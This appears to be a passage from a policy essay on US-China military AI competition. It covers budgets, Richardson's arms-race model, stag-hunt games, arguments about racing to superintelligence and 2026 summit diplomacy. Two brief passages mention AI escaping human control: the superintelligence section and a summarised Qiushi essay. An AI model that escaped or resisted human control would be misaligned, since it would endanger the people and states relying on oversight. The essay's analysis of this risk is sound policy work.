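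Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, applied this test to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions on rivalry and strength, but that military spending on AI fell far short. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, some 0.7 per cent of it. In October 2025 Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the share was about 1 per cent. In the 2021 paper he also objected to the word "arms", because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He sees armed forces competing over which can learn to use the technology well.

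Total military spending leads to a similar conclusion. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) estimated that China spent $336 billion in 2025, a rise of 7.4 per cent after inflation. That was China's fastest rise in a decade, but below Wallace's threshold. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent to $954 billion. Between 2016 and 2025, spending rose by 62 per cent in China and 11 per cent in the United States, or about 5.5 per cent and a little over 1 per cent a year.

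The fall in American military spending in 2025 is weak evidence about the rivalry with China. It happened mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as American spending. SIPRI's Nan Tian expects the fall to be short-lived, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, and Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

China spent 1.7 per cent of its economic output on its armed forces in 2025, the same as its average from 2016 to 2024. The United States spent 3.1 per cent and Taiwan 2.1 per cent. A government that was preparing for an early war of conquest or expected an attack soon would probably spend a growing share. China's steady share suggests that its military budget grows with its economy, which is a domestic cause in Wallace's terms. Hidden spending could weaken this inference, but a budget a fifth larger would still be only about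 2 per cent of output.

China may already spend more than the United States on military equipment. The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimates that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 4 December). It thinks China took the lead in 2022, by roughly $3 billion (Hindustan Times, *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year*). The Pentagon spends much more overall, but a large part of its money goes on operations, civilian staff and the upkeep of existing forces.

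The consultancy asked what it would cost the United States to buy equipment comparable to China's. If a Chinese yard builds a ship for $1 billion and an American yard would charge $2 billion for a similar one, this method counts $2 billion of Chinese spending. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reports that other researchers object to comparing costs by purchasing power, which adjusts for what money buys in each country, and think the Chinese figures are inflated. Jackie Deal, the consultancy's founder, answers that her team did not convert Chinese spending into dollars. News coverage quotes Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute most prominently among the critics, but he made his remark about "threat inflation" in June 2022, so it is not a reply to this estimate.

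Deal's method is reasonable for comparing what the two forces are acquiring, because a ship is equally useful whatever it cost. It is a poor guide to how hard each country is straining, which is closer to what Wallace wanted to measure. The $6 billion lead is less than 4 per cent of the Chinese total, and Beijing publishes no detailed prices, so the estimate could easily be wrong by more than the lead itself. President Trump wrote that China spends over $4 trillion on its armed forces, including subsidies, which is about twelve times SIPRI's estimate.

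### The budgets for military AI

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much the PLA spends on AI. A 2020 CSET study estimated that it was probably more than $1.6 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of China's military spending. The estimate came before most of the purchases that Probasco and colleagues examined.

The American figures are newer and much larger, though most are still requests. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in 2027, up from $225 million. The administration also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

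Much of the drone money would not pay for AI. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* divides a $53.6 billion drone request into $16.9 billion for unmanned vehicles, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for software and other ways to make machines work together, and $4.3 billion for institutions and staff. Adding the $4.5 billion to the AI infrastructure funding gives about $50 billion, or 3.5 per cent of the total American request.

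Congress will probably refuse most of this. The administration put much of it in a separate $350 billion bill, which Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)). The House committee's budget gives the autonomous warfare group $1 billion (MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*), and the Senate version adds $3 billion. Even $1 billion would be more than four times the group's previous budget.

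The full request of about $1.5 trillion would raise American military spending by more than 40 per cent in a year, far above Wallace's threshold. The Senate committee's version, at nearly $1.1 trillion, would be a record after inflation. But the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts it at 3.22 per cent of output, substantially below the Cold War average.

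China is also only part of the reason for the American increase in drone spending. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* attributes it mainly to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, where cheap drones forced defenders to fire expensive interceptors. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to keep speeding up military AI competition, because every armed force can see what works in them. Chinese planners may still assume that drones the United States bought because of Iran are meant for use against China.

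By Wallace's test, therefore, the two countries were fairly clearly not in an arms race in 2025. But a test of total spending can miss a race within the budget, because each country could respond to the other by moving money from older weapons to AI as fast as it was able while its total budget barely changed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says that if Congress rejects the extra money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some costlier conventional weapons to pay for drones and autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for such systems should begin operating by October 2027.

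### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, wrote down a simple mathematical model of how two rivals arm. With x for China's armaments and y for America's, it reads:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two arsenals grow. The first equation has three terms:

- **ky** is China's reaction to American arms. The larger k is, the more strongly China responds to each American weapon.
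- **−ax** is the drag of cost. The more China already has, the more it must spend on upkeep, and the harder it is to add to its forces.
- **g** is a constant push that would exist even if the United States had no weapons. Richardson thought of it as grievance, but ambition belongs here too.

For the United States, l, b and h have the same roles.

An extra American weapon leads China to add weapons, which leads the United States to add more. In the long run, China adds k/a units for each extra American unit, and the United States adds l/b for each extra Chinese one. A full round of reactions therefore multiplies the original increase by kl/(ab). If kl is less than ab, each round is smaller than the last, and the arsenals settle at a fixed level. If kl is greater than ab, each round is larger, and the race speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

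In both cases below, a = b = 0.3, l = 0.2 and h = 5. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

On the defensive reading, China reacts strongly to American arms and has little ambition of its own, so k = 0.2 and g = 5. The race settles because ab (0.09) is greater than kl (0.04). When nothing is changing, 0.3x = 0.2y + 5 and 0.3y = 0.2x + 5, so both countries settle at 50. If Washington armed only in reaction to China, h would fall to 0, and China would settle at 30 and the United States at 20.

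On the expansionist reading, China reacts weakly to the United States (k = 0.05) and pushes hard for reasons of its own (g = 15). China settles at about 59 and the United States at about 56. If h, the United States' own push, falls to 0, China falls only to about 56, while the United States falls to about 38. The table also includes a case in which Washington pushes harder, with h at 10.

| American push (h) | Defensive reading: China | Defensive reading: United States | Expansionist reading: China | Expansionist reading: United States |
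|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 59 | 56 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | 63 | 75 |

With h at 5, the size of China's arsenal is a poor guide to its motive, because the two possible sizes, 50 and 59, differ by less than estimates of Chinese spending do. China's response to an American change is much more informative. When h rises from 5 to 10, a defensive China adds 20 units and an expansionist one adds about 3. An American government would have to add 30 units to get ahead of a defensive China by 10, but only 19 to get ahead of an expansionist one by more than 12.

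A weak Chinese reaction would not prove that China is expansionist, because g includes every cause of arming other than American weapons. Fear of India or Russia would raise g, and so would subsidies that lead companies to make more drones than the PLA needs. China's steady military spending of 1.7 per cent of output looks like the effect of g. If China wanted only Taiwan, g would also be high until it had the island, and perhaps lower afterwards.

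The model's greater weakness is that the governments in it never think ahead. Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Real governments can guess how a rival will respond before they buy anything.

### The same contrast as two games

Game theory describes governments that think about each other's choices. Suppose China and the United States each decide whether to arm or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with China's value first.

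| Outcome | Both want safety | China is expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4, 4 | 3, 4 |
| China arms, the United States holds back | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| China holds back, the United States arms | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Both arm | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

When both countries want safety, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a passing hare because he fears the others will. Similarly, both countries do best if both hold back, so neither has a reason to arm if it trusts the other to hold back. But if one expects the other to arm, it does best to arm too, which is the security dilemma.

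How much each country needs to trust the other depends on the payoffs. If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States' expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from arming, so holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. If a country that held back while the other armed still got 1 instead of 0, perhaps because its existing defences were good, p would need to be only above one-half.

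The payoffs change if China is expansionist. China then gets 5 instead of 3 by arming when the United States holds back, and 2 instead of 0 by arming when the United States arms. Arming is therefore its dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the United States does. The United States can work this out and does better to arm as well. More trust would only hurt the United States, because it would hold back and get 0 instead of 2.

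Washington does not know which game it is in. The analyst who ended the Taiwan discussion giving pure defence a 24 per cent probability is far below the two-thirds threshold, so with these payoffs she would arm. But the game can differ from weapon to weapon. A China determined to take Taiwan would build landing forces whatever Washington did, yet it could still prefer that neither side let software launch nuclear weapons.

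### What is different about AI

In Richardson's model, each side reacts to what it believes the other has, and outsiders cannot count software as they count ships. For that reason, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that both sides might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

Overestimates alone can make a race much worse. In the defensive case, both countries settle at 50. If the United States always believes that China has 1.5 times what it really has, the effective value of l rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and China settles at 83 and the United States at 100. If China makes the same mistake about the United States, ab and kl are both 0.09, and the arsenals never settle. Satellite photographs eventually corrected the "missile gap" of 1960, but they cannot correct overestimates of software.

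But AI may also make some military preparations easier to detect. Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview that American intelligence saw Russia preparing to invade Ukraine, and that drones there make it hard to gather troops for an assault unnoticed. If AI makes large landing forces easier to detect, Taipei and Washington would get more warning, and an aggressor would gain less from a surprise attack.

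Civilian research complicates the race because companies pay for most AI work. Hindustan Times cites a Stanford estimate that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of nearly $8 billion a year. That is almost five times CSET's estimate of the PLA's annual AI spending. Some of the resulting technology will have military uses, though the investors may not have intended any. In Richardson's model, cheap civilian technology lowers a and b because each new military system costs less. If both fell from 0.3 to 0.2 in the defensive example, ab would equal kl, and again the arsenals would never settle.

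Scharre draws a more reassuring conclusion from the fact that both armed forces can get roughly the same technology. He thinks American companies are perhaps 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but the US military may be 5 to 10 years behind the companies in using it, so that lead has little military value. If he is right, governments have little reason to panic about each new model, though they might panic anyway.

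AI can also set off a competition that hardly affects budgets. If one side's software lets it find and strike targets faster than people can, the other side may feel forced to automate as well, even if the machines make worse decisions. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how Washington should respond if a rival automated in this way. Scharre calls the result an "arms race in speed" and compares it to the way trading software has caused sudden stock market crashes. No authority can halt a war the way stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices move too fast.

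The same hurry can lead armed forces to use poorly tested systems. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which then caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment (AI not quite doing what people want). Scharre worries that the PLA might also take chances because it feels behind, although the Chinese officers he has met want people to stay in control.

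Countries face pressure to move quickly whatever their motives. But mutual limits would suit a defensive China better than an expansionist one, because a defensive China would lose little by slowing down if the United States did too.

### Racing for a decisive lead

Leads in most arms races are temporary, but some American strategists think the first country to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, might gain one that no rival could overcome. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that could match people.

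In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the reasoning behind an AI arms race. That reasoning assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and mainly want to survive. The advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved in a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual gains, and if it could defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

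Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument, and then show that they make racing extremely dangerous:

- If China thought an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the data centres or chip factories first. It might hold back if it didn't understand what was at stake, if it never discovered the project, or if it expected to win the race. But the argument for racing assumes that it would understand, a project this large would be very hard to hide, and China would expect to win only if the race was close, in which case the United States might lose.
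- A system strong enough to defeat a great power would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control, and a race would leave less time to prevent that.
- Even under control, the system would give the people who ran it enormous power at home, which could end democracy in the United States.

They conclude that superintelligence creates a "trust dilemma", also known as a stag hunt, in which each country would prefer that neither raced but will race if it expects the other to.

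Their conclusion depends on the assumption that governments mainly want to survive. An invented example shows what can happen when a government has expansionist aims instead. Suppose that any government values winning the race at 10, and losing it or losing control of the system at 0. A government that mainly wants safety values its present position at 9, and an expansionist government values its position at 3. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 10 × (1 − c), where c is the chance of losing control. The first government therefore holds back once c is above 10 per cent, and the expansionist one only once c is above 70 per cent. If the rival races, either type of government will race too, because holding back means losing.

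The risk of losing control of AI can turn even an expansionist government's race into a stag hunt, but only if that government believes the risk is very high. A government sure that its engineers could control the system would race almost regardless. Chinese leaders' views on AI safety therefore matter as much here as their views on Taiwan.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and list three dangers of a race: being overtaken, causing a war and losing control of AI. They also find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, American leaders who describe the contest as a race to a finish line are describing a race that China has not joined, and could persuade it to join. The PLA's sonar programs and drone swarms are not evidence that China is racing, because an armed force can buy thousands of limited tools without trying to build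 superintelligence.

The two papers differ on how easily a country could check that its rival was holding back. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary civilian AI, so inspectors could recognise it. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Companies already train their most capable commercial models in enormous data centres, so inspectors might struggle to tell the last step towards superintelligence from the development of another product.

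### Whether arms races lead to war

Wallace's 1979 study also contained the best-known statistical finding on the subject. He examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. On these figures, a dispute was about 19 times as likely to end in war if it followed an arms race.

Critics disputed how Wallace coded his cases. He counted pairs of countries, so one large war could appear in the data many times, and many of the wars he counted were parts of the two world wars. He also decided whether two countries were in a race by multiplying the growth rates of their military spending. If one country's spending grew by 30 per cent and its rival's by 3 per cent, the pair would score 90, about the same as a pair whose spending each grew by 9.5 per cent, although only one country in the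 first pair was arming quickly.

In 1983 Paul Diehl recoded the disputes, combining the pairs that belonged to the same dispute and counting a race only if both countries had raised their spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. The link between arms races and war almost disappeared. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them. Diehl's result depends on very few cases, because only 12 disputes followed a mutual build-up and three of them ended in war. If one more had, the share would have been a third.

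Later studies revived part of Wallace's finding. In the 1990s Susan Sample compared the rival codings and found that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely before 1945, but found little sign of this in the nuclear age. Wallace and Diehl had looked only at countries already in a dispute, so they could not see cases in which an arms race had deterred one. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead studied pairs of long-term rivals, including their peaceful years, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Katzke and Futerman rely on this study when they write that arms races can cause conflict.

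China and the United States did not meet either Wallace's or Diehl's threshold for an arms race in 2025. China's 7.4 per cent is close to Diehl's 8 per cent, but he required both countries to reach that level for three years. If Congress passed the full American request for 2027 and China responded, the two countries could begin to qualify within a few years.

Even a strong statistical link between arms races and war would not show that the races caused the wars. A government planning an attack builds up its forces beforehand, and its intended victim arms when it notices. Germany and Britain both rearmed quickly in the 1930s, but Hitler's aims caused the war, and Britain would have been easier to defeat if it had refused to rearm. If China's aims are expansionist, a future Chinese-American race would probably be of this kind, and ending it would not remove the danger. If China's aims are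 defensive, each country would fear the other largely because of its weapons, so slowing the race would make war less likely.

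## Choosing a response when the motive is uncertain

Washington and its allies have to decide how to arm, and what to offer Beijing, long before anyone can be sure why China is building military AI. Crowe thought Britain could choose a policy without determining Germany's motive. That is harder with China, because a response suited to expansionist aims can do harm if China's aims are defensive, and vice versa.

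### Two errors and what they cost

If a state is expansionist, restraint towards it lets it choose when to move against a weaker opponent, as Hitler did with Czechoslovakia after Munich. The equivalent today would be leaving Taiwan short of mines, missiles and drones because Beijing objected to them.

Hostility towards a state that feels threatened makes it arm more, and may persuade it that war is coming and that it should strike first. Soviet planners drew roughly that conclusion about the United States from the design of American missile silos. Such hostility wastes money, but the greater harm is the added risk of a war between nuclear powers that neither side wanted.

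An invented table of losses makes the choice clearer. Higher numbers are worse.

| | China is expansionist | China is defensive |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States arms** | 20 | 40 |
| **The United States holds back** | 100 | 5 |

Arming brings some loss even when it is the right choice, because weapons are expensive and deterrence can fail. If p is the probability that China is expansionist, the expected loss from arming is 20p + 40(1 − p), or 40 − 20p. The expected loss from holding back is 100p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 95p. The two are equal when 115p = 35, so arming is the better choice when p is above about 30 per cent.

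A government can therefore be fairly sure that China is defensive and still be right to arm. How sure it must be before deciding not to arm depends on the losses from arming needlessly and from failing to arm against an expansionist China. People who agree about China's motives can disagree about those losses.

| Change to the table | Probability above which arming is better |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
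| Arming against a defensive China costs 80 instead of 40, because it could start a nuclear war | 48% |
| Holding back against an expansionist China costs 200 instead of 100, because Taiwan would be only its first conquest | 16% |
| Arming against an expansionist China costs 60 instead of 20, because deterrence would probably fail anyway | 47% |

The analyst who ended the Taiwan discussion with 27 per cent on open-ended expansion, 49 on a limited claim and 24 on pure defence now has to decide whether to count the limited claim as dangerous. If she counts only open-ended expansion, she is just below the threshold for arming, and holding back looks slightly better, with an expected loss of 31 against 35. But a China that wanted only Taiwan would still attack Taiwan. If she counts both, the probability of danger is 76 per cent, and the expected loss is 77 for holding back and 25 for arming.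 She might reasonably think that losing Taiwan alone would be much less bad than losing Taiwan and then Luzon. Even if she puts that loss at 40 instead of 100, the expected loss from holding back is 48, and arming is still clearly better.

The kind of weapon matters as well as the number. Sea mines and short-range missiles on Taiwan would wreck a landing force but could do little to the Chinese mainland. Long-range missiles and software that could find China's mobile nuclear launchers would frighten Beijing far more without doing much more to stop a landing. Spending on the first kind would lower the 40 in the table and leave the 20 about the same. Beijing cannot see what American AI has learned to recognise, so it has to judge from the weapons and sensors that Washington deploys.

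### Joining threats to assurances

Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen, three American specialists on China, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in late 2023 that threats over Taiwan work only if they come with credible assurances. They took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step deters him only if he believes he will be safe when he stops. Beijing has little reason to keep the peace if it expects to lose Taiwan for good anyway.

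Suppose Beijing expects a war over Taiwan to do it 50 units of harm and the permanent loss of the island to do it 80. If it sees a 20 per cent chance of losing the island if it holds back, the expected harm of holding back is 16, and it stays at peace. If it puts that chance at 70 per cent, the expected harm is 56, and it fights, although the American threat has not changed. Washington could send more weapons and raise the expected harm of war to 60. But if Beijing read the weapons as support for independence and raised its estimate of the chance of losing the island to 80 per cent, the expected harm of holding back would be 64, and it would still fight.

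Glaser, Weiss and Christensen therefore wanted the United States to strengthen its forces while showing that it would not use them to separate Taiwan from China permanently. They thought American officials should stop describing the island as a strategic asset to keep out of Chinese hands. They also wanted assurances from Taipei and Beijing, and suggested that President Lai's party consider suspending the clause in its charter that calls for independence.

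Sceptics reply that Beijing can accept each assurance, give nothing back and ask for another. There is some evidence for this from this year. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, reported in September that a White House review was still holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, after President Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". It expected China to seek further delay and to press Washington to move closer to the Chinese position on the island. In November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Trump told Xi that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". The State Department had removed that line from its website in February 2025, so Trump's statement was a gain for Beijing. Xinhua's account includes no Chinese promise about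 force in return, and the only remark on Taiwan it attributes to Xi is that Washington should "do the right thing".

Beijing's wording also leaves room for its demands to grow. The two governments agreed in September to base their relations on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability* reports that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said respect covers territorial integrity and each side's "core interests and major concerns". Since Beijing considers Taiwan its territory, an American promise of respect in Wang's sense comes close to accepting that claim.

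The sceptics are right about this year's pattern, but it doesn't refute the original argument. Glaser, Weiss and Christensen wanted a stronger threat, and delaying an arms sale weakens it. The assurances they had in mind are mostly political and don't require Taiwan to give up weapons. They do ask Taiwan's people not to talk about one possible future, and those people aren't represented at a summit between Washington and Beijing.

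The loss table can include a third policy, arming with assurances. Suppose its loss is 15 if China is defensive, because Beijing is less frightened, and 25 if China is expansionist, because the assurances concede a little. It is then the best choice when p is between about 12 and 83 per cent. If the sceptics are right that the assurances would turn into real concessions, and the loss against an expansionist China rises to 45, it is the best choice only between about 15 and 50 per cent. The analyst who puts p at 76 per cent would choose it in the first case and reject it in the second. Her choice therefore depends less on China's motive than on whether Washington can keep its assurances from growing into real concessions.

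Washington can offer an assurance in exchange for a specific Chinese concession, such as fewer coast guard patrols east of Taiwan. It can set an end date for the assurance and withdraw it if China doesn't make the concession.

### What Beijing has said about limiting military AI

Talks about military AI can provide evidence of China's motive, because Beijing has to say which limits it would accept. The prediction, made in advance, was that an expansionist China would seek limits on American forces and refuse any on its own means of invasion. So far the talks have barely covered China's means of invasion.

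The best-known commitment dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to a White House statement quoted in *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, an article in the Slovak newspaper Pravda. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar nuclear pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

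The Lima statement is welcome, but it is weak evidence of China's motive, because China would have agreed to it whether it was expansionist or frightened. Hardly any government wants a program to start a nuclear war, and Xi has a further reason to keep the decision in his own hands, since he distrusts even his generals. The statement also doesn't require China to let anyone inspect its command system.

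China's position at the REAIM summits, a series of conferences on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began, has become less cooperative:

- **The Hague, February 2023.** China joined the United States and dozens of other governments in a general call for responsible use.
- **Seoul, September 2024.** About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". The United States did, and China did not.
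- **A Coruña, Spain, February 2026.** Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Neither China nor the United States was among them.

None of these texts is binding, so an expansionist government that wanted to look harmless would probably have signed all three. China's refusals are therefore weak evidence of aggression, and the American refusal this year makes that evidence weaker still.

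The UN talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under a treaty on inhumane weapons, are more revealing because China has had to define what it would ban. In April 2018 it said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. That same month the PLA's air force announced a competition for intelligent drone swarms. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It defined an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what people expect of it.

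A weapon apparently needs all of these features to count as unacceptable, and it is difficult to think of one that any army would want. A swarm that chose its own targets would be acceptable if its operator could call it back. The swarm of 200 drones shown on Chinese television, with one soldier in charge, would clearly be acceptable. Beijing can therefore support a ban without giving up anything the PLA is known to have requested. The narrow definition would suit both an expansionist China that wanted swarms for a landing and a defensive one that wanted to use them against an American fleet.

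The Geneva group works by consensus, which lets a government support a rule while expecting another to block it. In late 2025 China abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution urging faster work on autonomous weapons, and the United States voted against it. The group's mandate allowed two sessions in 2026 to settle the elements of an agreement before the treaty's review conference in November, and expectations were low. Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing on 30 June that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define, and hoped the United States and China would take it up. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the same event that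 the two countries should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe.

In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, Beijing repeated its position that countries should develop military AI prudently and keep people in control. It has also argued for years that no country should use AI to seek absolute military superiority. That principle is hard to reconcile with the hopes of the PLA professor who wanted to open a generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries, although one professor is not the government. On nuclear weapons, Beijing said in the paper that the United States and Russia have a duty to cut first because their arsenals are far larger, and it rejected demands that China join their talks now. A weaker nuclear power would take this position whether it felt threatened or wanted time to build up before a war over Taiwan.

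A more surprising Chinese text, an essay published last month in the Party magazine *Qiushi*, warned that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials, so the essay is better evidence than a white paper would be of what Beijing wants its own people to believe. It also suits China's diplomatic aim of giving the UN the central role in governing AI. The essay is relevant to the race to superintelligence, where each side may hold back if it fears losing control and trusts the other to do the same. It is not relevant to Taiwan, because the Party could sincerely fear an AI that nobody controls and still want the island as much as ever.

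### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time.

After the May meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September both governments published lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, in which the two sides establish an AI dialogue, plan its next exchange for November and agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Under the same list, the two militaries will conclude, as soon as possible, a memorandum on preventing and handling crises. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish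 AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words.

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, but the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it respects the American wording. The difference is small, but it shows how an American official can report an agreement when Beijing describes only a courtesy.

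On 20 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on human involvement in military AI, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. He said in one sentence that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would make "joint guardrails" but gave no details, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

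In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention weapons or armed forces. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the White House had not yet published its own account when the article appeared. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement released after the talks. So far, the only source for it is what one American minister said on television.

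| Meeting | What either side published | What officials only said aloud | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two governments will hold talks on AI | – | What the leaders discussed |
| Washington, September | Both: an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. China's list also mentions a military memorandum, and the American one the term "super intelligence" | – | What would count as an incident, and whether either side would report one |
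| Shenzhen, November | China: AI should stay under human control, with no mention of military use | Bessent: people must be involved in major military operations. Trump: "joint guardrails" | Whether Xi accepted Bessent's wording, and how either side's weapons actually work |

Even if Xi agreed to exactly what Bessent described, the PLA might not have to change anything. A general who orders an invasion is a human involved in launching it, though software may then choose every target. The PLA has officially maintained for eight years that the commander decides. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has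 explained how the understanding will work.

The incident channel is more promising, although it too exists mostly on paper. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, its scope and operation were still unclear in November. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to run one, each government would first need rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and assign technical staff to the job. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks anything touching nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

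The channel is useful whether China's motive is expansionist or defensive. A Chinese scholar, summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An expansionist China would want to avoid that as much as a defensive one, since it would rather choose when to start a war. Because both would have this reason to agree to the channel, Beijing's agreement is almost no evidence of its aims. One side could even use the channel to mislead the other, by passing off a deliberate cyberattack as an accident.

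The choice of negotiators suggests that neither side treats the talks mainly as arms control. In November Bessent, who leads the American side of the trade negotiations, said he expected the dialogue to cover the testing of advanced models before release and ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, says the two trade teams now do most of the coordination on AI. In an earlier round under Biden, officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds that Washington saw those talks as a way to manage security risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship. Trade negotiators may be good at steadying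 a relationship, but they are less likely to know what a PLA targeting system does.

### Commitments that would separate the two readings

The commitments worth seeking from China would require an expansionist state to give up much more than a defensive one. Promises about software are easy to make and hard to check, so these commitments concern the ships, exercises and patrols that AI would support.

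| What Beijing could promise | Cost to a purely defensive China | Cost to a China that wants Taiwan | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval for every use of force | Small | Small | No reliable way; an update could reverse it overnight |
| A low limit on mobile piers, and no landing exercises with civilian ferries | Small | Large | Satellite photographs of shipyards and beaches; ferry movements |
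| Notice of large exercises weeks ahead, with foreign observers | Small | Large, because it loses surprise | Observers on the spot |
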